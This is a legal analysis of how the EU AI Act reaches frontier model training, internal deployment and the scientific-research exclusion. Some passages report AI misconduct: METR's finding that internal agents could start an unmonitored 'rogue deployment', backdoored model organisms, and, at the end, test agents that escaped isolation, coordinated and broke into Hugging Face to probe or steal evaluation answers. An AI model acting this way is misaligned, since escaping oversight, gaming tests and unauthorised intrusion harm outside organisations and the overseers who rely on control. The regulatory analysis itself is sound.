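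Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said in October 2026 that the Act covers the whole life cycle. This correctly describes what the Commission expects from companies selling models in Europe, and it matches the Guidelines, but it is too broad as a statement of law. It omits Article 2(8), which a commissioner's statement can't override. It is also misleading about models that never reach the market, because the Commission's own documents limit the early duties to models intended for the market. The Commission writes more accurately in its FAQ that the Act regulates GPAI models "that are placed on the Union market, including their development and use".

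### Models that are trained and never sold

A developer might complete a run, find that the model behaves dangerously and abandon it. If it had planned to sell the model, the Commission would have expected a notification. After the cancellation there is no placing on the market, hence no provider, and the duties that would have come with that status never take hold. The AI Office would know that the model exists and how much compute went into it, with no firm legal basis for asking what went wrong. (Staff may also go on using such a model, which raises separate questions.)

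If the developer never meant to sell the model, it probably doesn't have to notify, even under the Commission's interpretation, so the early duties depend on an intention that outsiders can't easily check. Most companies that spend tens of millions of euros on a run do plan to sell the result, so denying it would seldom be believable. A company could more plausibly say that it plans to sell in the United States and hasn't decided about Europe. The Guidelines don't explain how firm the intention must be, or what happens when it changes.

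If the developer in the example decides only on day 150 to enter the European market, the two weeks in Article 52 can't sensibly be counted from when the model passed the threshold, 100 days earlier. They would naturally be counted from the decision, making notification due on day 164. The training run would already have ended, so the developer could still assess the finished model before release but could no longer carry out checks during training.

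A developer can also use an unsold model to train one that it sells. In distillation, a smaller model is trained with the help of a large "parent" model, often on the parent's outputs. Suppose the parent took 10^26 FLOP to train and stays in-house, while the smaller model goes on sale in Europe. The European Commission lets the developer exclude the parent's training compute from the smaller model's total, although compute used to generate private training data still counts. The smaller model could then stay below 10^25 FLOP and avoid the systemic-risk duties, unless it matched the most advanced models in capability or the Commission designated it.

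The Commission might respond that a large model and the small one distilled from it are one model under its broad reading, since it mentions distillation among the techniques that make the boundaries between models hard to draw. If that argument succeeded, selling the small model would bring the large one under the Act. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the rule on compute, which recognizes that the large model may be a separate one and excludes its training either way.

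### Whether the AI Office could halt a run

The Act does not require a developer to wait for an answer after notifying. In the example, the developer could send its estimate on day 7 and finish the run on day 90 without hearing from the AI Office. The Office encourages informal cooperation during training, particularly for systemic-risk models, and the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice. A developer can decline to change anything in response to these discussions.

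Most of the Commission's formal powers concern the market, and restricting or recalling a model has little effect when nobody has received it. The power to require risk mitigation comes closest to a power to halt training, since pausing a run is one way to reduce the risk from it. To use that power against a new run, the Commission would have to show that the developer was already the provider of that model, that the model already counted as a GPAI model, and that Article 2(8) did not exempt the work. Under the current text, it would probably fail on at least one of these points.

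Designation does not extend the Act to training runs before release. Article 52 lets the Commission designate a systemic-risk model that it has discovered without being notified, for instance after a press report. The sentence granting this power doesn't mention the market, but it refers to a GPAI model, so the carve-out in Article 3(63) still applies. The duties that follow from designation also fall on a provider.

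Further training of a model already on sale is different because it no longer comes before release. The pre-market exclusion therefore doesn't clearly apply, and the developer is undoubtedly a provider. If the AI Office had serious concerns about a new round of fine-tuning, it could plausibly require a pause as a mitigation measure. Under the Commission's broad concept of a model, this would extend to unreleased versions that come from the same pre-training run. But a new pre-training run starts a new model, so this argument doesn't cover it. The Commission's power is therefore weakest over the runs most likely to produce a large jump in capabilities.

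During such a run, the AI Office can warn the developer that the Office may restrict the finished model in Europe. That is a serious threat to a company that relies on European customers, and it might well change the company's plans. A company that intends to sell only elsewhere, or to keep the model for itself, can ignore the warning.

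## Are models used only inside the developer's own organisation covered?

AI companies may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and some models are never released. Unlike California's frontier AI law, the AI Act does not expressly mention this internal deployment, and Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers it. In a 2026 chapter, he finds several ways to bring internal use under the Act, but they work better for AI systems than for models, and the duties that matter most for frontier AI fall on model providers.

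### Why internal use matters

The most capable models are often not yet public. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It found that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average, in a passage quoted by Pistillo. The gap can be longer, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI had in-house for six months before releasing it.

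METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mainly concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small-scale "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without humans knowing.

Developers also use their models to build the next ones. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That figure was for August, and in February it was under 1%. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a research non-profit, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, which means that a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the work itself, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic did not rate any of the work as AL5.

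Anthropic measured the share itself, using internal records such as Slack messages, and it doesn't show how much faster the research now goes. Other figures in Mint give a better sense of the scale. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a human. Human review of code had already become the constraint on Anthropic's work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

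Pistillo draws on *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, for the risks of internal use, which arise even if the developer never sells the model. An AI system that does AI research needs computing power and access to the company's code. It may also need permission to change how its successor is trained or overseen, or even its own oversight. Giving it more autonomy speeds up the work but leaves less room for human oversight. If each model then helps to build a better one, capabilities could grow so quickly that people can no longer understand or control the result. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses of an internal system.

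### Models that are already on sale

There is little doubt that the Act covers some of this activity. Anthropic's 26% figure is for Claude as a whole, and by August customers could buy several versions of Claude. Once a systemic-risk model is on the EU market, the provider's duties also cover its internal use. Under the European Commission's broad concept of a model, those duties extend to unreleased versions from the same pre-training run.

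Under Measure 7.1 of the Code of Practice, as Pistillo notes, a signatory's report on a model must also describe how the signatory has used it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Measure 7.3 calls for a high-level account of how the signatory will develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The Code lists the capability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. So the AI Office can learn something about AI-led research from the report on a released model, at least if the developer has signed the Code.

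It is unclear whether the Act covers models from a new pre-training run that the developer has not yet sold in Europe, or models that it intends to use only internally.

### Four routes for AI systems

The most direct argument that internal models are covered relies on the definition of putting into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Act doesn't define "supply", but Pistillo infers that it means making available. A developer that gives its staff in the Union access to an internal system would then be putting the system into service, wherever the developer is based. The definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between people inside and outside the developer's organisation. The system must also serve its "intended purpose", but the provider decides what that is, so it can be internal coding.

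Pistillo finds it unclear how the courts will read "in the Union". An agent may run on servers in Virginia while an engineer in Paris types the instructions. Under the Blue Guide, a product is put into service when the end user first uses it within the Union, which suggests that the engineer's location determines whether the use is covered.

A wide reading of "placing on the market" would also bring internal use under the Act. This reading depends on the words "in the course of a commercial activity". Pistillo points out that the Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and that the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation extends the phrase to use in a trader's own business. If the phrase has the same meaning in the AI Act, a developer places a system on the market when it gives the system to its own staff in the Union for their work.

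Pistillo doubts that this reading respects the natural meaning of the words. It would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service, except that the latter would also cover settings outside business. He also notes that the Act's drafters wrote "use in the Union" in one definition and "use on the Union market" in the other, presumably for a reason. Another difficulty is that, under the Blue Guide, there should be an offer or agreement between at least two persons. A company can't easily make an agreement with itself, but it might make one with a subsidiary, which is a separate legal person. A transfer from an American parent to its French subsidiary therefore fits the definition better than a transfer between two teams in one office.

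Article 2(1)(b) can cover internal use even without any supply of the system, because it applies the Act to deployers of AI systems who are established or located in the Union. The Act defines a deployer as one that uses a system under its own authority, which doesn't exclude a company using its own system. It also doesn't matter where the developer built the system. Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer's technical staff in the Union could be deployers when they use an internal coding agent. It seems more natural to treat their employer as the deployer, since they use the tool under its authority. A French subsidiary that employs them is plainly established in the Union, but an American parent whose staff work remotely from the Union is less clearly "located" there.

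Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Recital 12 describes outputs as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which internal systems also produce. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that runs a research system abroad and shares the results with its staff in the Union, who then use them. In his account, coverage depends on whether "output" includes the output of internal systems, which no court has settled.

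Pistillo doesn't rank these four routes. Own use looks strongest because an article of the Act contains those words, while the other routes require more interpretation. But all four bring only AI *systems* under the Act, and the duties attached to a system depend on its purpose. If a developer's Paris office uses an internal tool to screen job applicants, the tool is high-risk and will have to meet the Act's heavy requirements from 2 December 2027. A coding or research assistant is normally neither prohibited nor high-risk, so the Act can apply to it but require very little.

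### Two routes for models

Articles 53 and 55 are more useful against the risks of internal deployment, but they apply only if the model is placed on the market, because Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting models into service. Read on its own, that omission suggests that lawmakers left out purely internal models.

The wide reading of "placing on the market" would solve this for models, as it would for systems, by counting use in the provider's own business. It also has the same weakness, since Pistillo warns that it could remove most of the difference between the two triggers and might therefore never be adopted.

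He finds recital 97's integration rule, which covers a provider's own model inside its own AI system, more persuasive. His argument has three steps:

1. Frontier developers seldom use a bare model. To write code or run experiments, a model needs an interface, tools, computing power and permission to act, so the developer builds it into a system.
2. Giving that system to staff in the Union puts it into service, because the definition includes own use.
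3. Under recital 97, the model inside then counts as placed on the market, and its developer owes the duties of a GPAI provider.

A model that the developer has not built into any system would still not be covered, but few such models would do useful work. Pistillo speculates that the drafters saw no need to mention putting models into service in Article 2(1)(a) because the integration rule already dealt with it.

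He also argues that excluding internal GPAI models, together with the systems around them, would be odd for a law concerned with systemic risk. The Act would then cover an internal system built on a narrow, less capable model but not one built on the company's best model. But he concedes that this result might fit the Act's structure, since commentators have described its duties for GPAI models as a light version of those for systems.

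A developer could also invoke the exception in Article 3(63) for models used in research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A coding agent that helps to build the next model is doing development work, so the developer could argue that the agent's underlying model never became a GPAI model and that the integration rule therefore does not apply. The reply is that integration and internal use themselves count as placing the model on the market, so the exception no longer covers it. The dispute is somewhat circular, because each side assumes the point that the other disputes.

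The exception reads more naturally as covering work on the model itself, such as trying out a prototype, than the use of a finished model as a tool for building others. Pistillo makes a similar distinction about the pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8), which he takes to end when internal use begins. The developer's position would be weaker still if its lawyers and accountants used the model as well as its researchers. (A model built and used solely for scientific research has an exclusion of its own.)

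### Purely internal processes and systemic risk

Recital 97 also contains the strongest textual evidence against reading the Act to cover internal models. Under the recital, the Act's duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for supplying a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. A company that uses its own model to summarise staff meetings would normally be exempt.

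The exemption is one reason to think that internal use can be covered, since it would be unnecessary if internal use could never trigger the duties for models. The drafters seem to have assumed that a developer can place a model on the market by using it internally, and then to have exempted the harmless cases.

Under the next sentence of the recital, however, GPAI models with systemic risk should always be subject to the Act's relevant obligations because of their potentially serious negative effects. "In any case" and "always" are both absolute, and they conflict when a company uses a systemic-risk model for a purely internal process.

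One reading treats the second sentence as an exception to the exemption. A developer could then use an ordinary GPAI model for minor internal tasks without owing any duties for it, but would still owe duties for a systemic-risk model. The order of the sentences and the reason given both support this reading. A model that can break into computer networks may do serious harm from inside the company, whether or not it is essential to a product.

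On the other reading, the exemption survives even for systemic-risk models. "Relevant obligations" would mean obligations that already apply on some other ground, and a purely internal model would have none. "Always" would then serve as a reminder that systemic-risk models don't benefit from concessions made elsewhere, such as the exemptions for open-source models. The recital also excludes models used only for research and development before release, so "always" can't be literal.

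The first reading is better because it gives the sentence a purpose where the drafters put it. The sentence isn't needed to withhold the open-source exemptions from systemic-risk models, since the Act's articles already do that. But the first reading only removes the internal-use exemption, so a model still has to be placed on the Union market to be covered.

This limit follows from the legal effect of recitals. Pistillo cites *Casa Fleischhandels*, a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may cast light on how to interpret a rule. He also cites a long line of later cases, including *Nilsson* from 1998, for the principle that a recital can't derogate from a law's provisions. He cites the later cases when discussing recital 109, but they apply equally here. A recital can help explain what placing on the market means, but it can't impose a provider's duties on a company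 that hasn't placed a model on the market.

The same objection applies to the integration rule. The rule is easy to justify for a public chatbot, because customers can use the model. For a tool that only employees use, it comes close to adding the trigger that Article 2(1)(a) leaves out for models. The Court might still apply the rule to such a tool, since internal use is a kind of use and the definition includes free supply, but a developer would have a serious case against it.

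### The Commission's example

The European Commission's GPAI Guidelines include some internal uses at the end of their list of ways to place a model on the market. An internal use counts if the developer runs the model in a process that is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or that affects the rights of people in the Union. This matches recital 97, which exempts internal use only if neither condition is met.

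Pistillo uses the example to support the wide reading of "placing on the market", but it supports a narrower one. The example shows that the Commission doesn't require an outside customer. However, the Commission would not have needed the conditions if it thought that every business use counted.

Some cases are simple. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot in Europe and uses an unreleased model to check every customer's request for attempts to obtain dangerous information. If the developer would not run the chatbot without that check, the check is essential to the service. A model that ranks job applicants in Paris affects people's rights. A model that drafts the minutes of board meetings probably neither affects people's rights nor forms an essential part of a service.

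A coding agent is a harder case. The developer would say that its engineers could write the code themselves, more slowly, so the agent is convenient rather than essential. That argument was easy to make when AI wrote a small part of a company's software, but it is less convincing at a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes about 80% of the code, according to The Next Web. The argument also depends on what the code is for. An agent that keeps a commercial chatbot running day to day is close to "providing" a service. One that runs experiments for a future model is further away, because developing a product that doesn't exist yet isn't the same as providing it. On a narrow interpretation, AI-led research could therefore fall outside the example, even though it is the internal use that worries people most.

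The example also omits the Union market, which the eight others on the Commission's list all mention. It refers to the Union only in connection with people's rights. Read literally, it would mean that an American company places a model on the Union market by using it in Texas to support a product sold only in Canada. The Commission can hardly intend that, and it tells readers to interpret the examples in line with the Act's definitions, so presumably the product or service has to reach someone in the Union.

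The example also makes no special provision for systemic-risk models. If recital 97 takes them out of the exemption for internal processes, the Commission's two conditions shouldn't matter for them, and a systemic-risk model that staff in the Union use for trivial tasks would still be covered. The Guidelines don't address this point.

### Three uses of one coding agent

Suppose an American developer trains a model in a new pre-training run using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the systemic-risk threshold. The developer has not sold the model to anyone, but has built it into a coding agent that its staff use for ordinary engineering as well as research. The Act's requirements depend on who uses the agent and where.

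| Use | AI system | GPAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in Paris use the agent | Covered, but with few duties for a coding tool | Probably covered; Articles 53 and 55 apply |
| Only staff in San Francisco use it | Normally not covered | Probably not covered, unless the agent is essential to a product or service sold in the Union |
| Staff in San Francisco send its research output to Paris | Probably covered, but with few duties | Not covered merely because of the output |

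#### Staff in Paris

When the Paris staff start using the agent, the developer becomes its provider because it is supplying the system for its own use in the Union. Whichever company employs the staff is probably also a deployer. The Act's prohibitions apply, so the developer couldn't add a function that infers employees' emotions at work. As long as the agent is used only for coding, it is not high-risk and the developer has few other duties under the Act.

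The duties for the model are much heavier. Under recital 97's integration rule, the developer has placed the model on the market by building it into the agent and putting the agent into service. The developer would have to notify the Commission, if it had not already, and appoint a representative in the EU. The Article 55 duties would also apply, and they suit an internal model well. For example, the developer can test whether the agent would sabotage its work, as it would before a public release.

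Article 53 is harder to apply to internal models. The duty to inform companies that want to build the model into their own systems has no purpose when there are no such companies. The developer would also have to publish a summary of the training content, disclosing the existence of a model it had never announced. A developer could fairly cite both problems as evidence that Chapter V was not written with internal models in mind. The Commission could reply that a duty that benefits nobody places no burden on the developer, and that the summary need not reveal much.

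If the model had been trained with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP and was not among the most capable, the developer could try to rely on the exemption for purely internal processes. The dispute would then be about whether the agent was essential to a product. The developer of a systemic-risk model would first have to persuade a court that the exemption applies to such models.

The Act sets no minimum number of users, so a single engineer using a model in Paris might be enough to trigger the duties. The developer can easily avoid them by keeping new models away from its European offices until it is ready to release them. If METR's average is typical, those offices would work with tools about two months behind the ones in California. Some developers might accept that delay to keep the AI Office out of their internal work.

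#### Only San Francisco

If the developer does restrict the agent to San Francisco, three of the four routes by which the Act could cover the system do not apply. Nobody uses the system in the Union, no deployer is there, and the developer has not supplied it on the Union market. The integration rule does not bring the model under the Act either, because the developer has put the system into use outside the Union, and placing on the market under the Act means the *Union* market.

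The Commission could still rely on its example of essential internal processes. If the agent writes and maintains the software behind a chatbot that Europeans pay for, the internal process supports a service in the Union. But no one in the Union has access to the agent or the model inside it, and under Article 3(9) a model is placed on the market only if the developer makes it available there. A court would probably see the Commission's argument as regulating how a foreign company produces its goods, which is outside the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market".

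The last way the Act could apply is through Article 2(1)(c), which covers AI systems whose output is used in the Union. The agent's code runs in a service used in Europe, so one could argue that the code is such output. On that reading, any foreign firm that writes software with AI and sells it in Europe would bring its coding tools under the Act. The article doesn't clearly rule this out, but the result would be very broad, and it would cover only the AI system, not the model.

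Recital 97's sentence on systemic risk doesn't help the Commission either, because the developer is not yet the provider of this model. So the AI Office would have no firm basis for demanding an evaluation of an agent that might be running thousands of experiments at once. Outsiders may learn more through companies' voluntary commitments. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have. That arrangement doesn't depend on where Anthropic uses the model, but Anthropic sets the terms.

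#### Research output sent to Paris

Suppose the San Francisco team asks the agent to find a more efficient way to train models, then sends the resulting report and code to colleagues in Paris, who use them in their own experiments. Pistillo gives nearly the same example for Article 2(1)(c). If "output" includes the output of internal systems, the Act applies to the developer even though the agent runs only in California.

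The Act applies to the developer more clearly as a deployer than as a provider. The developer has not placed the system on the Union market or put it into service there, but it does use the system under its own authority, and the definition of a deployer includes no requirement about where the system is used. For a coding or research agent, the difference matters little, because neither role carries much burden unless the use is prohibited or high-risk. If the agent instead ranked candidates for jobs in the Paris office, the high-risk rules could apply from December 2027, and the developer's exact role would matter a great deal.

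Using an AI system's output in the EU does not by itself bring the underlying model under the Act's rules for GPAI models. Article 2(1)(c) refers only to AI systems, and the Act has no equivalent rule for the output of a GPAI model. The integration rule doesn't apply either, because sending someone a report does not put the system that wrote it into service. Pistillo writes that using a system's outputs in the EU triggers the Act's application, which may be right, but the systemic-risk duties don't follow from it. Giving an engineer in Paris a login to the agent may bring its model under Article 55, but sending the engineer everything the agent discovered, without a login, does not.

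## How far does the scientific research exclusion stretch?

A developer whose Paris staff use an internal model could also argue that the Act doesn't apply because of the research exclusion. Under Article 2(6), an AI system or model is outside the Act if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which it was "specifically developed and put into service". The exclusion also covers the output of such a system or model. The pre-market exclusion ends when a developer puts its model to use, but this one lasts as long as the model is used only for scientific research and development. It exempts the model from the whole Act, including the prohibitions, and has no size limit, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could in principle qualify.

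The research exclusion is worded narrowly, and Pistillo concludes that it does not exempt internal use in general, even though frontier developers call much of their work research.

### The words of Article 2(6)

"Specifically developed" concerns why the developer built the model. Pistillo takes the phrase to mean that the model was built for a single use. A company can't build a general assistant, give a copy to its science team and claim the exclusion for that copy.

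"Put into service" adds a second condition, on how the developer later uses the model. A model built for a physics experiment loses the exclusion if the laboratory later uses it to answer customers' emails. The Act defines putting into service only for systems, so for a model the phrase presumably means first use, alone or inside a system.

The phrase "sole purpose" rules out mixed use, so a model that both runs experiments and writes product code doesn't qualify. Publishing a model usually adds other purposes. Pistillo cites a 2023 paper by Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who argued that research is unlikely to be a system's only purpose once its developer releases it to the public. A university that lets anyone download a capable model therefore can't assume that the exclusion still protects it.

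The phrase "including their output" matters because output used in the Union can bring a foreign AI system under the Act. If the system qualifies for the exclusion, its developer can send results to Paris without bringing the system under the Act. A new model that an excluded system helped to train would have to qualify on its own. Treating the new model as "output" would strain the word, since it is not the kind of output that recital 12 describes.

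The "or" in "AI systems or AI models" creates a harder problem when a developer builds a general-purpose model into a system that does only scientific research. Pistillo suggests that it could be enough for either the system or the model to meet the test, though he notes that another chapter of the same commentary takes a different view. It seems better to test each separately, so that the Act still covers the general-purpose model inside an excluded research system. Otherwise a developer could take a model out of the systemic-risk rules by putting a research interface around it. Even then, the developer could argue that building a model into an excluded system doesn't place the model on the market.

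### Why recital 109 can't widen the exclusion

Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. Product-oriented research gets only the pre-market exclusion, so the Act can apply once the resulting system is in use. Under the recital, any other AI system also remains subject to the Act, even when people use it for research and development.

Recital 109 appears broader. It removes the need to comply for people who "develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes". It omits the words "specifically" and "sole", and "develop or use" suggests that scientific use is enough, whatever the developer built the model for. Read literally, it would exempt a company that runs one experiment on its own commercial model.

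Recitals aren't binding and can't derogate from an article, so Recital 109 can't turn "sole purpose" into "one purpose among several". Pistillo cites a line of cases for this rule, the latest of which is *Secab* (2026). The recital is still accurate for many of the people it mentions. For example, a biology laboratory that sends questions to a commercial model is not that model's provider, so it owes no GPAI duties anyway.

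Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?* points out that the recital lists scientific research as an alternative to non-professional use, which implies that scientific research is professional. Researchers employed by a company are therefore not automatically ruled out of the research exclusion.

### Chemicals law and data-protection law

The Act doesn't define scientific research, and EU law has no general definition. Lawyers have looked for one in two older regulations.

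Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, because it makes the same contrast as recital 25. REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. "Controlled conditions" means the laboratory limits people's exposure to the substance, for instance by allowing only qualified staff to handle it. Product and process research is scientific development "related to product development or the further development of a substance". Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency gives scaling up a production process in a pilot plant as an example.

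Pistillo draws two tests from this, scale and purpose. Scientific AI research would take place at laboratory scale under controlled conditions and would not aim to improve the developer's capabilities, products or training methods.

The other candidate is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which relaxes some of its rules for scientific research. Recital 159 says the term should be interpreted broadly, to include "technological development and demonstration, fundamental research, applied research and privately funded research". The GDPR sets no limit on the scale of the research.

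The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, published for consultation in April 2026, warn that the concept of scientific research "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning". The Board presumes that work is scientific if it meets six factors: a systematic method, ethical standards, verifiable results that the researchers share, independence, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute to science. An organisation whose work does not meet all six has to justify its claim that the work is scientific.

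Companies can meet these factors. In one of the Board's examples, a generative-AI start-up and a university study bias in AI models. An ethics board reviews the project, the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper, and the start-up may still use the results commercially. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases for its marketing strategy does not qualify.

The two laws can give opposite answers for the same project. Suppose a company uses thousands of chips to develop a cheaper way of training models, publishes the method and uses it for its next product. Under the REACH tests, this would be large-scale product research rather than scientific research. Under recital 159, it would count as scientific research because the recital covers applied and privately funded work. Publishing the method would also count in the company's favour under the Board's factors.

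REACH's purpose test fits the AI Act better than the GDPR's approach does, because recital 25 of the Act makes almost the same distinction. The GDPR counts technological development as science, whereas the AI Act puts product-oriented research in a separate category. Researchers who benefit from the GDPR's special rules must still adopt safeguards for the people whose data they use, but a developer that qualifies under Article 2(6) has no obligations under the AI Act. That is a reason to read the exclusion more narrowly. Even EU data law doesn't always define research as broadly as the GDPR does. Wolters Kluwer notes that recital 25 of the 2022 Data Governance Act excludes research that a business conducts to develop or improve its products or services.

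The scale test is less convincing. The AI Act has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit, and a very large project can still be research rather than product development. Pistillo himself points to the Large Hadron Collider, whose ATLAS experiment listed about 3,000 authors on its paper announcing the Higgs boson. The purpose test is also difficult to apply, because scientific findings often end up in products. Pistillo gives the example of an AI system that devises a new way for models to learn, which its developer then uses in its next generation of models.

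A definition of scientific research in the GDPR might eventually help. The European Commission has proposed one in its Digital Omnibus on data, a separate bill from the AI Omnibus. The proposed definition, as given in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), includes technological development and permits a commercial aim if the work also seeks to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing. The Presidency of the Council of the EU has suggested a definition closer to the Board's factors, with autonomy and verifiable results among its principles. In the European Parliament, a group of liberal members wants to state explicitly that developing and training AI models can be a topic of scientific research, while others would limit this to the period before release. The bill was still before the Council in June 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to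 the Referee* (2026). Any definition would apply only to the GDPR, though courts could consult it when they interpret the AI Act.

### Michèle Finck's criticism

Michèle Finck, a law professor at Tübingen, examined the Act's research exemptions in "In Search of the Lost Research Exemption", a 2025 article in *GRUR International*. According to the university's summary, she argues that they are ambiguous and difficult to apply, so researchers can't be sure when their work falls outside the Act. The exemptions may therefore fail to provide the safe space that lawmakers intended, and she calls for clearer guidance on how to interpret them.

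In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025) give researchers a warning similar to Finck's. Researchers need to know in advance whether the law covers their project, and a university may drop useful work if it can't tell.

For frontier AI, the same ambiguity can instead help a large company, which can afford to adopt a favourable interpretation and defend it later. The trade-press report *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* mentions potential misuse as well as uncertainty, because scientific and commercial objectives often overlap. Stakeholders have asked for more detail on how the exemptions work in practice, according to the EU website Interoperable Europe, which describes the guidance on the Act planned for 2026.

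### Four cases

In these cases the developer's staff in the Union use the model, so the Act could apply to it if Article 2(6) does not.

| Case | REACH tests | GDPR and the Board's factors | Position under Article 2(6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to misbehave | Meets both | Meets them if the researchers share their results | Clearly excluded |
| Small model trained for interpretability | Meets both | Meets them if the researchers share their results | Clearly excluded |
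| General model that automates the developer's AI research | Fails on purpose | Helped by recital 159, but probably fails the factors | Clearly covered if it has other uses; otherwise a question for a court |
| Company that will release nothing before superintelligence | Probably fails on both | Depends on what it publishes and why | A question for a court |

#### A model trained to misbehave

Safety researchers sometimes give a model a fault on purpose to study it. They call the result a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use. In one of Pistillo's examples, researchers gave models a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), then applied ordinary safety training to see whether the behaviour survived. In another, they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then audited it.

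A small model built from scratch for such an experiment meets every part of Article 2(6). Even without the exclusion, its developer would probably have no GPAI obligations. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/800 of the Commission's indicative figure for a GPAI model.

It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a company makes its model organism by fine-tuning a model that it sells. Under the Commission's broad concept of a model, the faulty version is the same model as the one on sale, which the company didn't develop specifically for science, so the Act would still cover it. This would add little work for the company, which already has to assess the model's risks, and it seems reasonable for that assessment to include a version the company has deliberately made dangerous.

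#### A model trained for interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to work out what computations happen inside a model. For one study, OpenAI trained models with an architecture similar to that of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and forced most of their weights to be zero, which left fewer connections to trace. Such models have little use as products, and Pistillo regards them as a good example of scientific research.

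The research model should still qualify for the exclusion even if the developer might later use what it learned to check its commercial models, because the research model was built only to be studied. Under the chemicals guidance, even routine quality control at laboratory scale counts as scientific research, and the Board's start-up could profit from its findings. But if researchers apply interpretability methods to a model already on sale, Article 2(6) doesn't remove that model from the Act, because its developer built it to sell.

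A model's size could cause a dispute over the exclusion. An interpretable model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would fail a scale test but could still satisfy the GDPR factors. Article 2(6) doesn't mention scale, so the developer would have the better argument as long as it used the model only for scientific research.

#### A general model that automates AI research

Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, but it clearly falls outside the exclusion. Anthropic also sells it and uses it to write ordinary software, so it has more than one purpose and wasn't developed specifically for science. The same is true of any general model that a developer uses in several departments.

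A developer that trains a separate model purely to automate its AI research, and never sells it, could argue that AI research is a science and the model's sole purpose. Recital 25 provides a strong counterargument if the research is meant to improve later products. Pistillo's examples of product-oriented work include better use of computing chips and training methods that repair weaknesses in current systems, and such a model would do this sort of work. He also raises the possibility that "scientific research and development" refers more broadly to projects of a scientific nature, and not to AI research at all.

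The GDPR would help the developer only partly. Recital 159 covers privately funded technological development, but a company that keeps its results secret to stay ahead of competitors would struggle to show that it is adding to society's knowledge. The Board accepts trade secrets as a legitimate reason to limit sharing, but sharing nothing goes further than that. The exclusion probably doesn't apply here, though only a court could settle it. The developer would have a stronger case if its model worked mostly on published safety research.

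#### No release before superintelligence

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and two partners launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. They said at the time that the company would release nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence, meaning a safe AI far more capable than people. Suppose a company with this plan opens a laboratory in Paris and its staff there use unreleased models to run experiments.

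The company can rely on the pre-market exclusion while it only trains and tests its models. Article 2(6) matters once staff start using the models as working tools. The company has described superintelligence as its first product, which makes it hard to deny that its research is product-oriented. Recital 25 doesn't require the product to be close to release, or even feasible.

The company could reply that years of fundamental research don't become product development because they might one day lead to a product. Much university science also aims at a distant application. That argument would be stronger for a company that published its results and had no settled plan to sell anything, and weaker for one that worked in secret and told investors to expect a return. No court has decided how remote a product must be before research towards it counts as purely scientific. If the company eventually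 sold its superintelligence in Europe, research would no longer be the model's sole purpose and the exclusion would no longer apply.

The Act has no procedure for claiming the exclusion, so until a case reaches court, the company decides for itself whether it qualifies. To challenge that decision, the AI Office would need to know how the models are used. Its power to demand such information applies to providers, and the company claims not to be one.

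## Does the Act apply when a model under test breaks into outside systems?

The Act normally does not cover training or testing before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into outside organisations' systems. Lawyers and the European Commission have since disagreed about whether the Act applies to such cases. The answer depends mostly on whether the model was already on sale in Europe.

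### What happened

The first case took place on 11–13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's August technical report. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's investigation, also published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, whereas The Next Web had reported in July that the aim was to steal its hidden answers.

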